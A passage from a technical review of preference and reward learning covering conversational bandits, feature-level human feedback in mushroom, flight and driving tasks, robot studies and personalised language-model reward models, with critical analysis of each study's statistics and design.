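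CLiSK has a similar condition in another form. It adds random noise to the key-term vectors, and the length of that noise grows with $\sqrt d$. Liu and colleagues prove a matching lower bound of $\sqrt{dT}$, but it assumes at most one question per round, so it does not apply to a version of CLiME that asks more. In their experiments, the number of questions CLiME asked grew only logarithmically with the number of rounds, and the new algorithms still had at least 14.6% less regret than the best earlier one, so the practical gain evidently needs fewer questions than the theory requires.

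ConDuel is the closest of these algorithms to the dueling bandits in the earlier section. Zou and colleagues adapted its bound to a system that observes clicks, and the table shows this version, which is $\kappa$ times larger than the bound for a system that asks no questions. The extra factor comes from the same cautious analysis as in the early dueling bandits and doesn't mean the questions do harm.

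HyConUCB avoids that factor. In its bound, $\bar v$ is the steepest slope of the click curve at any available item, and $\eta$ measures the information the questions add per round. Each question compares two key terms whose vectors have length at most 1. If the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, one question adds at most 1 unit of information across all $d$ directions. This limits $\eta$ to a quarter of the number of questions per round, however many features there are. With one question every five rounds and $\bar v=1/4$, the leading term falls by at most 9%.

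The larger gain is in the second term of the bound, which is of order $\kappa d^2$ without questions and $d^2/(\kappa^{-1}+\eta)$ with them. For $d=3$ and $\kappa=405$, asking a question every five rounds could reduce this term from about 3,600 to 170. Clicks provide little information when the user is almost certain to click on everything, but a comparison of two key terms cancels whatever they have in common, so it can still be close and therefore informative.

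In simulations with 10 features, HyConUCB had over 40% less regret after 5,000 rounds than an algorithm that learned only from clicks. This reduction is far larger than the leading term alone would suggest. Asking users to compare key terms mattered more than choosing the pairs carefully. With the strongest simulated preferences, picking pairs at random gave slightly lower regret than HyConUCB's own rule. The simulated users answered both kinds of question from the same $\theta$, as the theory assumes. *Comparison-based Conversational Recommender System with Relative Bandit Feedback* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier algorithm, without a regret guarantee, that also asks users to compare key terms.

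## Tests on visual tasks

Peng and colleagues tested their feature questions on mushrooms, and Basu and colleagues tested theirs on simulated drives. In both studies, a learner that received feature answers found a better reward from the same number of pairs than a learner that received only comparisons. But the feature answers required extra questions about each pair, and neither paper compares the methods at an equal number of answers.

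### Mushrooms and a simulated forager

Every mushroom in the task has a texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. Each feature has three possible values, which gives 729 different mushrooms. Peng and colleagues created six true reward functions, drawing the reward weights from the whole numbers between −2 and 2: two depend on one feature, two on three features and two on all six. A simulated person who makes no mistakes then answered questions about random pairs of mushrooms. The table shows the four kinds of data they compared, with each description counted as one answer.

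| What the learner receives | Answers per pair |
|---|---|
| The comparison | 1 |
| The comparison and a feature-level comparison for each feature | 7 |
| The comparison and a description of the relevant features, used for swapping | 2 |
| All of these | 8 |

Peng and colleagues trained each model with five random seeds and measured the probability that the learned reward gives to the truly best mushroom. The full method, which uses both feature-level comparisons and swapping, reached a high probability with the fewest pairs. The learner that received only preference comparisons did worst, and leaving out either addition made the results slightly worse than the full method's. The full method's advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. The paper presents these results as curves and does not give the size of any gap. Its error bands cover differences between seeds, but there are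 only two reward functions at each level of sparsity.

Peng and colleagues write that swapping helped with all three kinds of reward, which is hard to reconcile with their method. When all six features matter, a perfect description includes all six and leaves nothing to swap, so the learner has exactly the same data as with comparisons alone. Any advantage in that condition must come from chance or from a supposedly relevant feature whose randomly drawn weight happened to be 0.

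People see pictures of the mushrooms, but the learner probably doesn't. The reward model is a linear network, the paper mentions no component that processes images, and swapping works directly on feature values. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a learner can recognise the features in a picture.

### Why one relevant feature gives the largest gain

Perfect answers reveal only how the weights order the mushrooms. The table gives the number of possible orders and its equivalent in bits. The last column gives the share of random pairs in which both mushrooms have the same reward, assuming the three values of each feature are equally spaced and equally common.

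| Relevant features | Possible orders | Bits needed to identify one | Bits gained by naming the relevant features | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 33% |
| 3 | 1,120 | 10.1 | 4.3 | 15% |
| 6 | 4,032 | 12.0 | 0 | 9% |

When only one feature matters, naming it supplies most of the missing information. The learner then only has to find out whether a higher value is better or worse. The first pair that differs on that feature shows this, and reaching such a pair takes 1.5 random pairs on average. With comparisons alone, the learner needs at least 3.6 pairs on average, even if it knows that only one feature matters, because each answer gives at most one bit. When all six features matter, the learner finds out from their names only that none of the weights is zero.

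Ties widen the gap further, because the simulation records each one as a preference for the second mushroom. With one relevant feature, this affects a third of the comparisons. Swapping the irrelevant features corrects for it. Two tied mushrooms have the same value on the relevant feature, so exchanging the other five turns each mushroom into the other. That copy keeps the original label and therefore contradicts the original pair. Together, the pair and its copies only push the irrelevant weights towards zero, their correct value. The learner with comparisons alone has no such copies, so some of its disadvantage comes from how the simulation records ties.

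### Pairs, baselines and scale

The curves are plotted against the number of pairs, so they don't show how many extra questions the person answers. With seven answers per pair, feature-level comparisons reduce the total number of answers only if they cut the number of pairs by more than a factor of 7. For example, if they cut it from 60 to 20, the person would give 140 answers instead of 60.

Descriptions require much less input, because the simulated person names the features that matter to the reward as a whole. The description is therefore the same for every pair, and the learner needs it only once. But it also tells the learner exactly which weights are non-zero, which makes the test easier than real use. Simply deleting the unnamed features would give the same benefit here, but Peng and colleagues don't include that method as a baseline.

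The tests don't include a penalty on the weights either, although the gain is largest for rewards where such a penalty should help. With one relevant feature out of six, the theoretical rates are proportional to 6 for the plain MLE, 1.8 for the best sparse estimator and 1 for a fit to the named feature. In a problem this small, the unknown constants could easily change how the methods compare. Still, based on these rates, a sparse baseline might close much of the gap without asking the person about features.

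The measure of success is a separate problem, because the probability given to the best mushroom rises with the size of the fitted weights. The simulated answers contain no noise, so that size depends on when training stops. For example, suppose the best mushroom in a basket of four beats each of the others by one step on the only relevant feature. A learned weight of 1 gives it a probability of 0.48, a weight of 2 gives 0.71 and a weight of 4 gives 0.95, although all three weights produce the correct ranking.

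Swapping can add as many as 31 copies of each pair, and the paper sums the loss over all pairs, so the same training schedule can produce much larger weights with the copies than without them. Some of the reported advantage may come from these larger weights rather than from better knowledge of what the person wants. Measuring the reward lost, or rescaling every estimated weight vector to the same length before comparing probabilities, would separate the two effects.

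### People applying rewards they were given

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They assigned 12 to each of three conditions: comparisons only, comparisons plus feature-level comparisons, and both plus written descriptions. Each person answered 30 questions, five for each of the six reward functions. Reward models trained on answers from the third condition again gave the best results, especially for sparse rewards.

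The participants answered from a reward function they were given, not from their own tastes. They learned to read the function and calculated each mushroom's tastiness from it, using a sheet that showed which features had non-zero weights. The study therefore shows that people can apply a stated rule and describe it well enough for a learner to use, but not that they know which features drive their own preferences, which is the harder requirement in practice.

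The survey asked about effort and frustration, and Peng and colleagues also recorded the time spent. The table gives the t statistic and p-value for each of the other conditions against the comparison-only condition. The differences appear to be comparison-only minus the other condition, so a negative value in the last two rows means more frustration or more time in the other condition.

| Measure | Adding feature-level comparisons | Adding feature-level comparisons and descriptions |
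|---|---|---|
| Could communicate the best mushroom accurately | −1.81 (p = 0.08) | 0.29 (p = 0.77) |
| Found it easy to describe preferences | 2.31 (p = 0.02) | 0.16 (p = 0.43) |
| Felt frustrated | −3.07 (p = 0.01) | −0.87 (p = 0.19) |
| Time on the task | −1.86 (p = 0.03) | −0.24 (p = 0.41) |

People who answered feature-level comparisons found the task harder and more frustrating than the comparison-only group did, and took longer. Those who also wrote descriptions did not differ significantly from the comparison-only group. Peng and colleagues conclude that describing important features is more natural than giving feedback on every feature. But by their account, the people who wrote descriptions also answered all the feature-level comparisons, and it would be surprising if the extra work made the task less frustrating. Each condition had different people, so chance differences between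 the groups could plausibly explain the result.

A non-significant result from 12 people per group is also weak evidence of equal effort. If the full method increased frustration by half a standard deviation, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in three. The reported statistic corresponds to an increase of about 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a decrease of roughly 0.5 to an increase of 1.2. An earlier workshop version of the paper states that participants felt "equally able" to communicate their preferences. The published version reports only no significant difference, which is all the data support.

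The paper reports 11 degrees of freedom for every test, but a standard t-test on two independent groups of 12 has 22. Eleven would fit a paired test on 12 people, which this design does not allow. The paper describes the tests as one-tailed, but the p-values in the first row fit a two-tailed test. Recalculating with 22 degrees of freedom doesn't change which results are significant at the 5% level, so these are probably reporting errors.

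### Learning how someone wants a car to drive

Basu and colleagues asked for one comparison per pair and the single feature most responsible for it, which is less information than Peng and colleagues asked for. Basu and colleagues' driving task has seven features: the car's distance from the lane centre, its distance from the road edge, its alignment with the road, its distance to other cars, its speed, whether it keeps to the right lane, and whether it avoids reversing. The learner chose its questions from a pool of 7,000 pairs of drives. Basu and colleagues ran it with 20 true weight vectors and up to 40 questions for each.

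In the first simulation, the passengers answered both kinds of question perfectly, and feature queries improved all four measures of success. The table gives the F statistics, which compare the variation due to question type with the remaining variation. The last column converts each F statistic into the share of variance that question type explains after accounting for the other factors.

| Measure | F(1, 778) | Share of variance explained |
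|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the true weights | 374.02 | 32% |
| Probability given to all weights close to the true ones | 33.60 | 4% |
| Alignment of the most probable weights with the true ones | 4.89 | 0.6% |
| Reward lost in test environments | 10.14 | 1.3% |

Feature queries had a large effect on the probability the learner gave to the true weight vector, but a small effect on how well the car would drive. A learner that uses only comparisons can spread its belief over many weight vectors and still have a good best guess. The last row therefore matters most when choosing a method for a real car. The analysis also overstates statistical significance, because it treats many points along the same learning curves as separate observations. Its 778 degrees of freedom come from only 20 true weight vectors.

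For a more realistic simulation, Basu and colleagues ran a small pilot study to estimate how reliably people answer. The estimated reliability coefficient for comparisons, which the paper calls rationality, was 1.6 when people answered only comparisons and 5.65 when they also answered feature queries. If one drive is better by 0.5, a person with a coefficient of 1.6 picks the worse one 31% of the time, and a person with a coefficient of 5.65 picks it 6% of the time. When two drives are nearly tied, one answer from the more reliable person gives about 12 times as much information about the weights.

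Explaining a choice may make people think more carefully about it, and participants in the pilot said that feature queries improved their comparisons. But the method with feature queries also tended to select different pairs, in which the drives differed on only a few features and were easier to compare. A learner could select such pairs without asking about features. Separating the two explanations would require asking both kinds of question about the same pairs.

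The second simulation gave each method its own reliability for comparisons. Feature queries again did better on every measure, with F statistics above 335. These runs had about 100,000 degrees of freedom, so even an effect that explained 0.3% of the variance would produce an F statistic that large. A figure caption gives reliabilities of 5 for comparisons only and 2 for comparisons with feature queries, which is inconsistent with the pilot, where the order was the opposite. If the caption is correct, feature queries did better even though the comparisons used with them were less reliable. If the labels are reversed, part of the advantage comes from assuming that people compare more accurately when they also answer feature queries.

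Basu and colleagues also varied how reliably the simulated passengers named features, while the learner assumed a fixed reliability coefficient of 2.5, below the pilot estimate of 3.8. As the feature answers went from random to perfect, performance rose from about the level of comparisons alone to the level with perfect feature answers. The learner therefore doesn't seem to need an exact estimate of the coefficient, at least when the comparisons contain no errors, as in this test.

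### Passengers with their own preferences

The laboratory study is the best evidence from either paper that feature answers help with people's real preferences. Ten students, all with at least a year of driving experience, answered 20 comparison-only questions and 20 with feature queries, according to their own taste. The learner fitted a separate reward to each set of answers. In each of ten new environments, the students then chose between the best drive under one reward and the best drive under the other.

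The students chose the drive learned with feature queries 74% of the time. They also rated it significantly higher on whether it matched what they wanted, whether it matched what they expected, whether they would like to ride in the car, and whether it balanced safety and efficiency well (F statistics from 10.00 to 15.05). Each student made ten choices, so the 100 choices are not independent, and the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 100.

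Both methods used 20 questions, but the feature version required up to twice as many answers, so the study cannot show whether 40 plain comparisons would have done as well. Basu's kind of feature query, a choice among seven features, can provide up to 2.8 bits per answer, compared with at most one bit for a feature-level comparison between two options. It could therefore reduce the number of answers needed as well as the number of pairs, provided people can identify the right feature.

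The students accepted the extra work of answering feature queries, giving them average ratings on a seven-point scale of 5.8 for usefulness and 6.3 for improving their ability to compare the drives. Peng's participants found feature-level comparisons frustrating, but they had to answer six for every pair, about preferences that were not their own.

### Later studies with robots

More recent robot studies partly support the claim that feature information speeds up learning. But most use that information differently, and none tests Peng's feature-level comparisons or swapping on images.

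In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had the robot tell people which feature it was unsure about and then ask for new demonstrations. The robot finds such features by checking how much they vary across demonstrations. If a person consistently keeps a cup upright but carries it past a laptop at very different distances, the distance from the laptop probably needs clarification. In simulation, this approach usually recovered the reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about randomly chosen features.

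The results with people were less clear. Twelve participants guided a real robot arm after receiving no instruction, watching the robot's current behaviour or hearing an explanation of which feature was uncertain. On a scale where the test movements span a range of 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 after an explanation and got worse by 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two conditions. But the learner gave extra weight to the uncertain feature only in the explanation condition. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weighting, the demonstrations given after an explanation also made the reward worse. The benefit therefore came largely from using information about what the person was paying attention to. Explanations did not significantly reduce workload, and participants had no clear favourite among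 the conditions.

Merker and colleagues' follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons, which makes it more relevant to convergence. In simulation, discarding the robot's initial estimates for neglected features raised the learned reward by 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten, relative to a standard active learner that treated all the demonstrations as equally reliable. The improvement came from correcting a misleading starting point rather than from getting more information per answer.

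Telling people which features to attend to had mixed effects. In simulation, explanations without the corrected starting point led to a lower final reward than standard comparisons. In a study with 12 people, however, both the corrected starting point and the explanations significantly improved the reward after ten comparisons, and each made the other more effective. The results may differ because the simulated people ignored every feature that the explanation did not name, whereas real people may have kept the others in mind. Ten comparisons may also be too few for the disadvantage seen in simulation to appear. As in Peng's study, the participants followed stated objectives, and the explanations always named the correct feature.

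Explanations also made the comparisons easier to answer and reduced workload. This differs from Peng's result for feature-level comparisons, probably because the robot named the feature and the person still had only one question to answer. But some participants found the focus restrictive. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, which is the trade-off a learner needs comparisons to measure.

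Other work collects reasons for preferences with aims other than faster learning. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds free-form explanations to comparisons so that the reward depends less on features that only happen to accompany good behaviour. Nayak and colleagues conclude that their reason labels provide additional supervision and a more interpretable reward, but they don't claim faster convergence.

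A learner can also get more information from each question by asking for a ranking. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had a vision-language model rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot at work. In each of three tasks, at least one ranking length matched or beat the other methods' average success rates. Picking the best of three lengths after seeing the results favours rankings, so this is only modest evidence for them. The rankings also came from a model rather than people, who may tire or struggle to rank several similar images.

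The most direct evidence for faster learning from images comes from Yang and colleagues, whose learner received camera images and data from the robot's joints. A person watched one movement and suggested an improvement in words. In two simulated environments, the learned reward approached the true preferences after fewer questions than with pairwise comparisons. Each result is an average over three simulated people, with three random seeds for each.

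Ten people then tried both methods on a real robot that had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. They rated the language method 23.9% higher on average across several attributes, and each answer took 11.3% less time even though they had to type it. Watching one movement instead of two presumably saved time. Nine people found the language method time-efficient, compared with one for comparisons, but eight found comparisons convenient, compared with six for the language method.

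These savings don't count the 321 robot movements and nearly 500 sentences that Yang and colleagues collected before the user study to teach the model how words relate to differences between movements. That work is worthwhile if many people later use the same robot for similar tasks. For a single user, a few hundred ordinary comparisons might take less effort.

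## Tests on language tasks

Peng and colleagues' second task uses flights instead of mushrooms and gives the learner descriptions that people wrote. The options are still rows in a table, so only the descriptions involve language. Training reward models for language models is harder because the options themselves are text.

### Booking flights from written descriptions

Each flight has eight features. Four are numbers: the price, the number of stops, the length of the longest stop, and how long before a meeting the flight arrives. The other four show whether the airline is American, Delta, JetBlue or Southwest. A true reward function gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

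The descriptions come from a dataset that Lin and co-authors published in 2022. They showed people three flights and a reward function, and asked them to describe the best flight under that function. One person wrote "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". Peng and colleagues picked 20 reward functions at random, along with their descriptions, and used GPT-4 to turn each description into a list of relevant features. They also converted each set of three flights into two comparisons, each between the best flight and one of the others.

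Peng and colleagues report that the full method, which combines feature-level comparisons with swapping, learned a more accurate reward from fewer examples than comparisons alone. As in the mushroom task, they plot the probability given to the best option, with error bands that cover only differences between seeds. But the 20 reward functions are a broader sample than the six used for mushrooms.

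Humans contributed only the wording of the descriptions in this experiment. The reward functions were random, so the writers were describing preferences that were not their own. The preference labels and the answers about individual features were simulated from the same functions. The reported comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the descriptions and how much from eight error-free feature answers per pair.

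The descriptions probably left out many features that mattered. If each weight is equally likely to take any of the five values, 6.4 of the eight features matter on average. The description quoted above includes only two, and about one reward function in 800 would have two or fewer features that matter. Such omissions are natural because people were originally asked to describe the best of three particular flights. They had no reason to mention price if the number of stops was enough to identify the flight.

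Swapping pushes the weights on these omitted features towards zero. In the full method, the simulated feature answers counteract this because they cover every feature, including those the writer didn't mention, so the method may still work here. A learner that used only descriptions and comparisons would lack this correction.

### What a parsing error does

GPT-4 does much more harm by missing a relevant feature than by marking an irrelevant one as relevant. When it misses a relevant feature, the swaps push a weight towards zero that should not be zero. If the learner uses the same list for every pair, more pairs repeat the mistake. When GPT-4 marks an irrelevant feature as relevant, the learner makes no swaps for that feature and has to learn its weight from the other answers. This is somewhat less efficient, but more data will correct the mistake.

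For independent features that differ by one step, dropping a weight of 1 adds about 1 to the squared error. The average squared length of the weight vector in this task is 4, so missing one feature can add an error equal to a quarter of that. A parser should therefore mark uncertain features as relevant. Peng and colleagues did little to refine their prompt and expect better prompts to improve the results, but they don't report how often GPT-4's lists were right.

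Even a perfect list of zeros and ones loses information, because it records which features matter but not the signs of their weights. Another person in the dataset wrote that more stops were good and long stops were bad. This gives the signs of two weights, but with only the list, the learner has to find them from other answers. A parser that also recorded "more is better" or "less is better" would have used more of what people wrote.

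Swapping also causes a problem with the airline features. Suppose a person prefers an American flight to a JetBlue flight and names only American. Swapping the JetBlue feature produces one flight that belongs to two airlines and another that belongs to none. A linear reward can still score these impossible flights, and the swap pushes the JetBlue weight to zero as usual. This is harmless if the person likes all the unnamed airlines equally, since adding the same amount to all four airline weights doesn't change any comparison between real flights. But if they prefer Southwest to JetBlue and didn't say so, the swaps erase the difference between those two airlines.

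### Sparse rewards on hidden activations

The features in a frozen language-model reward model are unnamed activations, so nobody can say which ones matter. The learner can still assume that only a few matter and look for them by putting an $\ell_1$ penalty on the final layer, or head.

Yao and colleagues tested this with two small language models, Pythia-70M and Llama-3.2-1B. The datasets were rm-static, which has about 76,300 pairs of responses with human judgments, and SHP, which consists of Reddit answers. In each test, they measured a head's accuracy on new pairs with and without an $\ell_1$ penalty.

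For the frozen-network test, they trained only the 2,048-weight head of Llama-3.2-1B. They set the penalty strength to $0.5/\sqrt n$ for $n$ comparisons, following the theory, without tuning it. The penalty raised accuracy at every sample size on both datasets, by at least 3% according to the paper. The table shows the share of weights that remained non-zero, with the approximate number in brackets.

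| Dataset | 800 comparisons | 3,200 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| rm-static | 4.5% (92) | 7.5% (154) |
| SHP | 4.2% (86) | 7.2% (147) |

The gain suggests that a learner can benefit from sparsity without asking anyone about features. However, a head without any penalty is a weak baseline at these sample sizes. With at most 3,200 comparisons for 2,048 weights, some setting of the weights probably fits every training answer, in which case the baseline's result depends on when training stops. Any penalty on large weights might then help. To show that sparsity itself matters, the experiment would need to compare the $\ell_1$ penalty with a penalty on the squared weights, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero.

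The number of non-zero weights also grew by about two thirds as the data quadrupled. If exactly 90 activations determined people's preferences, a well-chosen penalty should keep roughly those 90 regardless of the amount of data. The growth suggests that many activations have small effects, which become detectable as the penalty weakens. There is no strong reason to expect exact sparsity here, because sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the activation vector leaves the set of possible linear rewards unchanged, but usually turns a weight vector with only a few non-zero entries into one with no zeros.

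When Yao and colleagues trained the whole network on rm-static and applied the penalty only to the head, accuracy rose by 0.9% for both models. This figure is somewhat optimistic because it is the peak of a curve they fitted to the results for many penalty strengths, but the average accuracy was above the baseline over a wide range of strengths. A smaller gain is plausible because the network can now change its activations to suit the head, and the theory for fixed features no longer applies.

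### Learning a new person's weights from a few answers

Fitting thousands of weights separately for every person would take far too many comparisons. One can instead learn a small set of features from many people's answers, freeze them, and fit only the weights for each new person. If $\phi$ has 32 entries instead of 2,048, the plain rate of $d/n$ falls by a factor of 64.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use this approach. Each person $h$ has the reward

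$$r_h(x,y)=w_h^\top\phi(x,y)$$

for response $y$ to prompt $x$. During training, the learner adjusts the shared features and every rater's weights together, which requires knowing which answers came from the same rater. For a new person, it keeps $\phi$ fixed and estimates $w_h$ by logistic regression. The paper's printed loss omits the function $\sigma$, which an implementation needs in order to turn reward gaps into probabilities.

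Barreto and colleagues tested the method on simulated raters with opinions on 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs. Each rater either likes or dislikes each property and always chooses accordingly, which gives $2^{13}=8{,}192$ possible raters. The learner, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, was not given these properties and had to learn useful features from the raters' choices on about 61,000 response pairs from UltraFeedback.

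With 32 learned features and 10 answers from each of 500 people who were not in the training data, the learner predicted about 70% of their choices. Thirty answers were enough for it to adapt well, and 50 made it only slightly more accurate. Predicting most choices correctly is easier than determining all 32 weights, which 10 answers can't do. Ten answers also can't identify the person exactly, since they provide at most 10 bits and choosing among 8,192 equally likely people takes 13.

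Thirteen direct questions, such as "do you like long responses?", would fully determine the preferences of these simulated people. But the learner would have to know the 13 properties in advance, and real people would have to know and report their own tastes. Learned features avoid both requirements, but they require a large dataset from other people.

Three alternatives did worse with the same 10 answers. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model was no better than not adapting at all. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned from pooled answers don't capture how people differ. Another possible reason is that this layer has about 2,000 weights instead of 32, far too many to fit with 10 answers. Barreto and colleagues give a similar explanation for why a nonlinear version did poorly. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two large language models of the time, did no better than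 chance when given the 10 answers as examples in their prompts. But a preference for fewer adverbs is unusual, so this result may not show how well they would predict ordinary tastes.

As a step towards real preferences, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models in place of people. They trained on all but one of the models, then adapted to that one using 50 of its answers. In most cases, the method matched or significantly beat both the unadapted model and the refitted last layer. Before the test, they removed every pair on which at most two of the reward models disagreed with the majority, so the results cover only the questions on which personalisation can help most.

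Their theory also has implications for collecting the training data. With a fixed number of raters, part of the error bound remains however many answers each rater gives, because the raters may not represent everyone else. For a fixed total number of answers, the bound is lowest when every answer comes from a different rater. But the bound describes how closely the training loss matches the loss on the whole population for a given model. Learning the features requires several answers from the same people, because single answers can't show that people who like short responses also tend to like plain ones.

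### Choosing the questions for each person

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same linear reward and also choose which questions to ask. Their method, PReF, starts from a table of answers with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. It fits a few features, and weights for each person, that together reproduce those answers. This problem isn't convex, so PReF initialises training with a standard matrix decomposition and penalises large weights to keep training stable.

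For a new person, PReF uses the uncertainty rule from the section on choosing pairs. It finds the direction in which the person's weights are least certain and generates two responses whose features differ along that direction. On PReF's simulated users, 15 answers to questions chosen this way gave the same performance as more than 40 answers to random questions.

The first test used 84 people simulated by a language model, each with two traits, such as a preference for short or formal responses. The table compares PReF with two earlier personalisation methods, VPL and PAL, after different numbers of answers from a new person.

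| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The meaning of these percentages is unclear. The text describes them as AUC-ROC, the probability that the learner scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, but the table's caption describes them as win rates against the original language model's responses. On either reading, PReF is no better than VPL after five answers but continues to improve after ten. Identifying one of 84 people takes at least seven perfect yes-or-no answers, so fast learning is possible in this test partly because the people are so simple.

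Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF, which learns from a user's answers, with personalisation based on users' own descriptions of what they want. They used PRISM, a dataset of preferences from about 1,500 people around the world, many of whom wrote instructions for how a language model should respond to them. Responses that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised responses 61.9% of the time. PReF's responses beat the unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after five answers and 80.2% after ten.

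This result suggests that a few comparisons can be more useful than a person's account of what they want. But a language model supplied the additional preference labels and judged the responses, so the test doesn't show what the PRISM participants would have chosen. The two methods also used the information differently, since PReF searched for responses with a high estimated reward, while the written instructions only went into the prompt. A fairer test of self-description would turn the instructions into weights and run the same search.

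The evidence from real people comes from 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of responses. PReF learned from each volunteer's first 15 choices. In the other 15 pairs, one response was GPT-4o's usual one and the other was adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers chose the adapted response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. That interval is about twice as wide as it would be for 420 independent choices, which is appropriate because choices by the same person are related.

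The features in this study came from the simulated people, so they transferred at least partly to real people. But the adapted responses may have been better for everyone, for example because most volunteers liked more detail. Showing some volunteers responses adapted to someone else would separate the effect of personalisation from general improvement.

The learned features still have no fixed meaning. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that any invertible mixing of the features, with a compensating change to the weights, leaves every reward the same. The data therefore can't show whether "formal" and "short" are two separate features or the real features are combinations of them. To interpret their features, they selected the main directions of variation and asked GPT-4 to describe the responses at either end. Some of the labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", resembled traits they had used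 to create the simulated people.

*From Weights to Words* (2026) presents a method meant to let people read and edit what a preference model has inferred. The method uses a linear reward on the frozen features of a language encoder, and a language model describes the two ends of each preference dimension. One description is of a film viewer "who prioritizes plot over character arcs". With such descriptions, a learner could ask feature-level questions about dimensions it had discovered itself. The answers would help only if people's understanding of each description matched how the dimension affected the reward.

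### Changing one attribute of a text

A text does not have separate entries for features such as length and tone, as a mushroom does in a table. Suppose a person prefers a long, accurate answer to a short, inaccurate one and says that accuracy was the reason. Swapping the lengths also changes the accuracy, because shortening the first answer may remove facts and lengthening the second may add errors.

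For text, the exact equivalent of a swap would be what the writer would have produced if only one attribute had been different. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) call generating such texts intractable and approximate them with a language model's rewrites. They acknowledge that the rewrites may also change other attributes.

Even a small side effect can distort a weight. Suppose the learner already knows that useful detail has a weight of 2, and a rewrite meant to change only length makes an answer one unit shorter but also removes 0.3 units of detail. If the learner records the two versions as equally good, it will look for a length weight that satisfies

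$$\theta_{\text{length}}\times1+2\times0.3=0.$$

The solution is −0.6. Length itself has no effect on this person's preferences, but the learner concludes that they dislike long answers.

The method of Srivastava and colleagues, Crome, avoids rewriting the irrelevant attributes directly. It works as follows.

1. **List what matters.** A language model lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance to the question.
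2. **Change a relevant attribute.** The language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of these attributes. The learner records a preference for the better version.
3. **Change the question.** The learner takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question, and records a tie.
4. **Filter.** It keeps only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong, and trains on them together with the original data.

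The third step does much the same job as pragmatic augmentation. Suppose the first answer is one unit longer and one unit more relevant than the second, so $\Delta=(1,1)$. Under an unrelated question, neither answer is relevant but the difference in length remains, so $\Delta=(1,0)$. Recording a tie gives the loss

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\theta_{\text{length}})-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\theta_{\text{length}}),$$

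which is smallest when the length weight is zero. Swapping the lengths of two otherwise identical options and keeping the label would give exactly the same average loss. Changing the question works without a list of irrelevant attributes, since it affects every attribute that doesn't depend on the question.

This is also its main risk, because some of those attributes matter. Most people would prefer a polite irrelevant answer to an abusive one, but recording a tie teaches the learner that they have no preference. The second step can counteract this if the list of relevant attributes includes safety or politeness.

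Crome improved average accuracy by up to 5.4% on RewardBench, which tests reward models on chat, safety and reasoning. Accuracy rose by up to 13.2% on safety and up to 7.2% on reasoning. Crome also gave consistent gains when the reward model was used to choose the best of several responses, including on GSM8K's mathematics problems.

These results support training on targeted rewrites, but they don't test what can be learned from the features people leave out when they explain a choice. In pragmatic augmentation, the person who made the choice says which features mattered, whereas Crome uses a language model to identify the attributes that should matter to everyone. Crome therefore suits attributes that nearly everyone values, such as accuracy, better than matters of taste. For example, it would treat a real preference for short answers as an error.

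### Adding measured features to a reward model

*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses votes from Compar:IA, a French site where people vote between two language models' responses. It fits a Bradley-Terry model with a coefficient for each language model and coefficients for differences in features that software can measure in the existing text, such as formatting and length. The features have names, so this is close to the linear rewards in the mushroom and flight tasks. The feature coefficients describe associations that remain after allowing for stable differences between the language models, but they don't prove that formatting caused anyone's vote.

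Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, add measured features to neural reward models. They use the length of the response, a toxicity score, an indicator of whether the response refuses the request, and its similarity in meaning to the prompt. If $h$ is the network's internal vector and $f$ the list of four features, the reward has the form

$$r(x,y)=w^\top h+a^\top f+\sum_{i,j}b_{ij}h_if_j.$$

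The last term lets the effect of a feature depend on the text. For example, refusing a dangerous request can be good and refusing a harmless one bad, which a single weight on refusals can't represent. The paper writes this term as an entry-by-entry product, which is undefined for vectors of different lengths, but the coefficient dimensions it gives fit the sum above.

Oprea and Bâra trained ten models with and without the extra features on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which has 160,800 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs. Pairwise accuracy rose by 7 to 11 percentage points for every model. The best model was a DeBERTa that others had already trained as a reward model. The table shows its results with each feature added separately and with all four together.

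| Input | ROC-AUC | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 | 72% |
| Text and refusal | 0.76 | 74% |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 75% |
| Text and similarity | 0.79 | 77% |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 | 78% |
| Text and all four | 0.84 | 83% |

With 8,550 test pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is about half a percentage point, so random variation in the choice of test pairs can't explain a gain of 11 points. All four features are functions of text that the network already receives as input, so they add no new information about the person's choice and can help only by making learning easier. The interaction term also adds four coefficients for every entry of $h$, and the reported tests don't show how much of the gain comes from the features and how much from this extra flexibility.

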